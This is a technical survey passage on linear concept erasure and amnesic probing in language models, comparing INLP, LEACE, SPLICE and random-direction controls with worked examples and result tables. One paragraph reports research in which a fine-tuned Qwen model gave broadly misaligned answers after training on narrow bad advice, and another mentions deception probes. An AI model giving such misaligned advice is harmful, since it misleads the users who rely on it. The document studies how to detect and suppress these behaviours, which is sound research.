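Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, removed a series of grammatical properties, including tense, gender, number and person, from the word representations of BERT models for English, Spanish and Hebrew. They wanted vectors that keep a word's meaning but ignore its inflection. They extended INLP to several properties in two ways:

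- The regressive variant runs INLP for one property and projects the representations before it starts on the next property.
- The non-regressive variant runs INLP for every property on the original representations and applies all the projections at the end.

Levy and colleagues evaluated the two using probes and a test that needs no training. The test takes four words, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped", and picks the one whose vector fits least well with the others. "Bumped" is the odd one out in meaning and "strolling" in grammatical form. The table gives the results for English, and the other languages followed a similar pattern.

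| | Before | Regressive | Non-regressive | Ideal erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score for grammatical properties (F1) | 92.8 | 46.4 | 64.2 | 37.5 |
| Picks the odd meaning | 77.5% | 41.1% | 88.7% | 87.8% |
| Picks the odd form | 9.4% | 20.2% | 3.6% | 0.2% |

The regressive variant does better on the probes, but the other variant does better on the word test. Random choice would pick each word 25% of the time, and the regressive variant moved both percentages towards 25%. It probably damaged the vectors in general, as INLP's extra rounds did in earlier experiments. If so, a low probe score would indicate damage as much as successful erasure.

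Levy and colleagues note that the regressive variant depends on the order of the properties, since removing one may affect how the next is removed. They compare the two variants but not different orders, so the size of this effect remains unknown. They also say that order doesn't matter for the non-regressive variant. But that variant multiplies the projection matrices together, and when the directions overlap, the product generally depends on the order. A later projection can also reintroduce a direction that an earlier one removed, which may be one reason the probes still found so much. Projecting once onto the space orthogonal to all the directions would avoid both problems.

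*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses a similar product of projections in one of its deception probes. As in ordinary INLP, the product is safe for a single concept if each new probe direction is orthogonal to the earlier ones.

### Removing or estimating concepts together

Researchers with labels for several concepts can also erase them all in one step. LEACE accepts a list of labels and removes the space spanned by their covariances with the activations, so researchers don't have to choose an order. A linear probe then can't recover any single label, but it may still recover combinations of them. If a researcher erased truth T and polarity A from the statements about cities, the product TA could remain, and a probe could still read truth from the affirmative statements. Treating the four combinations of truth and polarity as four classes would remove TA as well, but this would remove a third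 dimension from the activations.

Erasing every label doesn't help a researcher who wants to keep one of the concepts. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) estimate the wanted and unwanted directions together in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*. Their method trains two probes at once and requires the probes' weight vectors to be orthogonal. It projects out wanted directions until none is left, takes the best unwanted direction from what remains, and repeats the process to find more unwanted directions. A direction counts as unwanted only if it predicts the unwanted label better than guessing does and better than it predicts the wanted label.

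The second condition prevents a typical failure of INLP. When the activation is (S, N) and the labels are correlated, INLP removes N first. S still predicts formality through the correlation, so INLP removes S too and leaves nothing. Joint estimation stops after removing N, because S predicts truth better than it predicts formality.

Holstege and colleagues tested the methods on data without the correlation. Their method, joint estimation, beat INLP and LEACE on simulated data and two image data sets, though the simulated concepts were orthogonal by construction, which favours it. The text data set was the closest to a problem of style. The task was to detect whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was a pair of exclamation marks at the end. Joint estimation did about as well as LEACE there, and Holstege and colleagues suspect that BERT's representations of the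 two concepts overlapped. They also tested a BERT model trained only on examples without the exclamation marks, so removing the concept should have done no harm. Joint estimation was the only method that did not reduce the model's accuracy. Swapping the roles of the wanted and unwanted directions in the procedure made little difference.

SPLICE, the method from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, instead erases one label while preserving the activations' covariance with another. In one experiment, it removed gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of three Llama models while preserving factual gender, as in "waitress". The table shows how much a one-point increase in a profession's stereotype score or factual score multiplied the odds that the model would continue with "he" instead of "she", so a value of 1 means no influence.

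| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, factual | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE did, but in Llama 2 7B the influence rose well above its original level, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the model's behaviour is preserved. The method sometimes fails in middle layers, where it can distort the activations more. The paper also proves that if a researcher trains a new linear classifier on the edited data without a penalty on the weights, any two projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions, so choosing SPLICE over another such projection makes no difference.

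The table below compares these methods on the two small examples, where the aim is to remove formality N and keep truth S. The last row uses He and colleagues' version of LEACE, which removes the covariance with formality separately for true and false statements.

| Method | Correlated labels, (S, N) | Overlapping directions, (S+N, N) |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| LEACE | (S − 0.6N, 0) | (S, 0) |
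| SPLICE | (S − 0.6N) × (1.56, 0.94) | (S, 0) |
| Joint estimation | (S, 0) | a compromise, since the correct weights are not orthogonal |
| LEACE within truth classes | (S, 0.6S) | (S, 0) |

Overlap in the model does not harm LEACE or SPLICE here because the labels are independent. When the labels are correlated, both methods leave the biased score S − 0.6N. In that case, as He and colleagues proved, no edit can hide formality both overall and within each truth class while keeping a linear truth signal, so preserving the covariance with truth cannot solve the problem. Erasing formality within the truth classes leaves only S, but S still predicts formality to the extent that true statements are more often formal.

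He and colleagues also estimate how much overall erasure lowers a score's AUROC. Suppose a truth score has an AUROC of 0.90 among statements of the same style, and the truth and style labels have a correlation of 0.6. Their formula assumes that the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group, and that the erasure doesn't change the ranking within each style. It gives an AUROC that falls to 0.70 for true formal against false informal statements and rises to 0.98 for true informal against false formal statements. The overall AUROC falls to 0.77 because most pairs that differ in style are of the first kind. These estimates followed the measured losses on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces.

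No linear edit can remove style and keep truth if the activations' covariances with the two labels point in the same direction, because setting one covariance to zero also sets the other to zero. SPLICE assumes that the directions differ. They coincide when every true statement in the sample is formal and every false one informal, and adding informal true statements and formal false ones can then solve the problem. But if the covariances remain parallel in a balanced sample, the overlap is in the model. For example, a layer might contain truth and formality only as the sum S+N. Removing all linear information about style from its activations would then also remove all linear information about truth.

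## Testing whether the model used what was removed

A probe shows what someone with labels can read from a network's activations, but the network's later layers may not use that information. Suppose the activation is (S+N, N) and the network's output is the second coordinate, N. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers S exactly, yet changing S never changes the output.

To test whether a network uses S, a researcher can erase S from an activation, run the rest of the network on the edited activation, and see whether the output changes. The result can depend on the erasure method. The table compares this network with one whose output is the first coordinate, S+N.

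| Edit | Activation afterwards | Output, second coordinate | Output, first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (S+N, N) | N | S+N |
| LEACE | (N, N) | N | N |
| Mean projection | (0, N) | N | 0 |
| INLP, one round | (S/2+N, S/2+N) | S/2+N | S/2+N |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

LEACE gives the right answer for both networks. The first is unaffected, and the second loses only S. Mean projection exaggerates how much the second network relies on S, because it also deletes N from the first coordinate. INLP changes the output even when the network doesn't use S.

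### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this idea to the language model BERT. They erased a linguistic property from the last layer with INLP, passed the edited activations to the part of the model that predicts words, and measured how often it predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. If erasing the property lowered accuracy more than the control did, they concluded that the model uses it.

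| Property | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
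| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any edit, because its input included the word it had to predict. Probes identified phrase boundaries accurately, but erasing that information did not hurt word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasure hurt word prediction.

BERT's errors provide further evidence. In a version of the experiment that hid the word from BERT, erasing coarse part of speech reduced accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Random removal left accuracy on determiners at 84%, so the loss of part of speech fits these errors better than general damage does.

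### Controls that remove too much or too little

Worryingly, however, word accuracy in the table was always lower when INLP removed more directions. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three properties and compared INLP with methods that remove only about one direction per class. The table below gives the word accuracy after each edit.

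| Edit | Syntactic relation | Part of speech, fine | Part of speech, coarse |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (779, 765 and 240 directions) | 8.7% | 14.6% | 73.0% |
| Equally many random directions | 4.7% | 4.9% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection (41, 45 and 12) | 79.5% | 65.4% | 86.9% |
| Equally many random directions | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE (41, 45 and 12) | 86.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |
| Equally many random directions | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

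With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones INLP found for two of the three properties, so the test could not show that BERT uses those two. For fine part of speech, this contradicts the original study. INLP took 17 rounds, compared with 13 in the original, and accuracy after random removal was 4.9% instead of 56.5%. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, so removing over 700 random directions destroys almost all the information in them. The count of removed directions can exceed 768 because some of them overlap.

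Erasing the property with mean projection or LEACE always did more harm than the control. A probe for syntactic relation was 14.3% accurate after either edit, but word accuracy fell by 14.6 points with mean projection and only 7.3 with LEACE. The difference is probably because mean projection also deletes unrelated variation, as in the small example. The results come from single runs on one model.

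These smaller controls have the opposite weakness of removing too little variance. On average, k random directions in d dimensions contain k/d of the variance, or about 5% for 41 directions in BERT. Concept directions usually contain more. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that, for syntactic relation, the average cosine between activations before and after the edit was 0.97 with random directions and 0.83 with mean projection. The squared cosine is the share of an activation's squared length that remains after a projection, so the random control removed about 6% and mean projection about 31%. Some of the 14.6 points could therefore be due to how much mean projection removed, rather than to the concept it targeted.

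The mismatch can be larger for a single direction. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), the learned direction contained 1.6–4.8% of the total variance, while random directions averaged 0.05–0.26%. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out that in a layer of width d, a random direction has an expected squared overlap of only 1/d with any fixed direction, so this baseline is set by the layer's width. Exceeding it is weak evidence in a layer with thousands of coordinates.

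A better control removes as much as the real edit does. Haghighatkhah and colleagues chose random directions that follow the variance of the data. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control for sparse autoencoder features that adds random features one by one until their combined contribution is about as long as that of the features under test. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares LEACE in BERT with random erasure of equal energy. But if a matched control does as much damage as the real edit, that doesn't prove the concept is unused, because high-variance directions may contain other information that the network needs, or part of the concept itself.

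In a second control, Elazar and colleagues restored the erased information by attaching the correct label to each edited activation, then retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the label can account for the damage. In the later study, accuracy recovered to 96.6–96.8% with mean projection and LEACE for all three properties, but only to 87.1% for syntactic relation with INLP. Attaching labels to unedited activations already raises accuracy three or four points above the original 94%, so that higher figure is the right baseline. Retraining may also repair damage unrelated to the label.

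The choice of control still matters in AI safety research. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on narrow bad advice, after which 27.7% of its answers in a broader test were misaligned. Projecting out a small "persona" subspace throughout training reduced this to zero, while projecting out a random subspace with the same number of dimensions changed nothing. But removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The comparison with a random subspace therefore shows that the persona subspace matters for this training, but not that it matters specifically for broad misalignment.

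### Erasing the answer and keeping only the subspace

When erasing a concept doesn't hurt a network's performance, the network may not use the concept, or the erasure may have failed. In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) tested amnesic probing on a task with a known solution. BERT and RoBERTa models had to decide whether a sentence implies the same sentence with one noun replaced. For example, "No dog barked" implies "No poodle barked", but "A dog barked" does not imply "A poodle barked". The answer depends only on how the two nouns are related and on whether the rest of the sentence allows a noun to be replaced with a more specific or a more general one.

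One RoBERTa model was 79.8% accurate. Erasing either feature with INLP changed its accuracy by no more than 0.1 points, and erasing both together raised it by 0.3. Even erasing the correct answer lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with 16.5 points in another RoBERTa model.

Rozanova and colleagues suggest that INLP removed too little from a wide layer that stores information redundantly. The last test also shows that the erasure was incomplete. New probes predicted the answer from the edited activations only 41% of the time, but the model's own classifier was still right 78% of the time on the same activations. Erasing the task's own label is therefore a useful first check. If that doesn't hurt the model's performance, then finding that the erasure of another concept is also harmless isn't evidence that the model doesn't use that concept.

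Levy and colleagues found a similar gap when they erased gender bias from BERT's word representations. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, but the correlation between a word's original bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours fell only from 0.64 to 0.60.

Rozanova and colleagues then tried the opposite test, mnestic probing, which deletes everything except the directions that INLP found. As they kept more of these directions, accuracy rose quickly for the correct answer, for the two features combined and for the relation between the nouns. For the sentence context, it rose little faster than with random directions. Some sets of only three random directions matched the original accuracy while others did far worse, so a researcher needs many random draws. Because accuracy tends to rise with every added direction, only the comparison between the INLP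 and random curves is informative.

Keeping only a subspace can also mislead. In the small example, keeping only the part of the activation along the probe (1, −1) leaves (S/2, −S/2). The network whose output is the second coordinate then returns −S/2, although its output normally doesn't depend on S. The test shows that the kept directions can determine the output when the rest of the activation is removed, but not that they normally do.

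### Recovery and compensation in later layers

A concept erased at one layer may be recoverable at later layers. Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase coarse part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, then trained new probes on the later layers. When the input words were not masked, these probes lost only 6–13 points after erasure in the first seven layers, and 17–46 points after erasure in higher layers. INLP removes only linear information, so later layers can make the concept linearly readable again from what remains.

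AION-1 is a model that estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance, from brightness measurements and images. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) showed that the model uses a galaxy's apparent size. When they replaced the images with compact blobs of the same brightness, the R² of the redshift predictions fell from 0.93 to 0.56, and the drop was largest for the most extended galaxies. But deleting the attention head from which a probe could best read size had almost no effect, because the other heads contained the same information.

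They then applied LEACE after the first of the model's twelve blocks. The R² of a probe for size fell from 0.903 to 0, but was back at 0.909 after the attention step of the next block. Erasing size lowered the R² of a redshift probe at the end of the network by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for an eraser fitted to shuffled labels, so the restored information did not fully replace what was erased. The shuffled control only partly supports this conclusion, because LEACE with shuffled labels changes the activations on average about as much as removing a random direction would.

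The same study also found the reverse. Probes could hardly read the amount of dust in a galaxy from another attention head, but deleting that head reduced the redshift R² for the dustiest fifth of galaxies from 0.86 to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues could not determine what the head computes.

Later layers can also offset a removal without restoring the concept. Suppose one neuron adds 10 to the score for "true" and a later neuron responds by subtracting 3. Deleting the first neuron removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 7. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found many such counterweights in four language models that judged whether statements were true. They varied the strength λ of an early truth signal from 1 (normal) through 0 (absent) to −1 (reversed), and fitted the contribution of each later component as

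E = own + γλ.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components and found that 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, 52 of them negative. These 52 already oppose the signal in normal operation, so the apparent repair is the end of that opposition. They chose components whose weights linked them to words for true or false, so the proportion may differ elsewhere in the models.

Whole layers show a similar pattern. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. When they deleted a layer's contribution, the next layer often added something similar, mostly in early layers. They caution that such deletions put the model in states that do not occur in normal use.

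One remedy is to remove the direction at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this in all 80 layers of a model to suppress its tendency to derail. The number of derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction instead resulted in 19 and 23 derailed responses.

Repeated removal can also do more general damage. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) studied artificial damage that imitates language disorders, and tested whether removing a matching direction after every block would undo it. In older models, this undid all nine impairments. But eight of the nine were also undone by at least one of three random removals, and six were undone by all three. In a set of 54 impairments, removing the matching direction also changed the answers of undamaged models every time.

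Researchers can check for both problems. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) erased syntax with LEACE, then probed the encoder's last layer to see whether syntax had returned. It also tested word-for-word translation, which needs little syntax, and found that performance fell only slightly.

### What each result supports

| Result | Supported conclusion | Main alternative explanation |
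|---|---|---|
| Erasure does more harm than controls matched for variance | The network uses the removed directions for this task | The directions also carry a correlated concept |
| Erasure and controls do similar harm | None about the concept | Both edits remove too much |
| Erasure does no harm, but a later probe can read the concept | None about use | Later layers recovered it |
| Erasure does no harm and the concept stays unreadable, while erasing the task's own label does harm | The network probably doesn't need the linear information at this layer | It uses nonlinear information or has a backup |
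| Keeping only the subspace works better than keeping many random ones | The subspace can drive the output | The network normally relies on something else |

The alternative in the first row can occur even with a perfect edit. Suppose the activation is (S, N), the network's output is N, and S and N correlate at 0.6 in the sample. Erasing S with LEACE leaves (0, N − 0.6S), so the output changes even though the network ignores S. If LEACE is instead fitted on examples where S and N are independent, it leaves (0, N) and the output stays the same.
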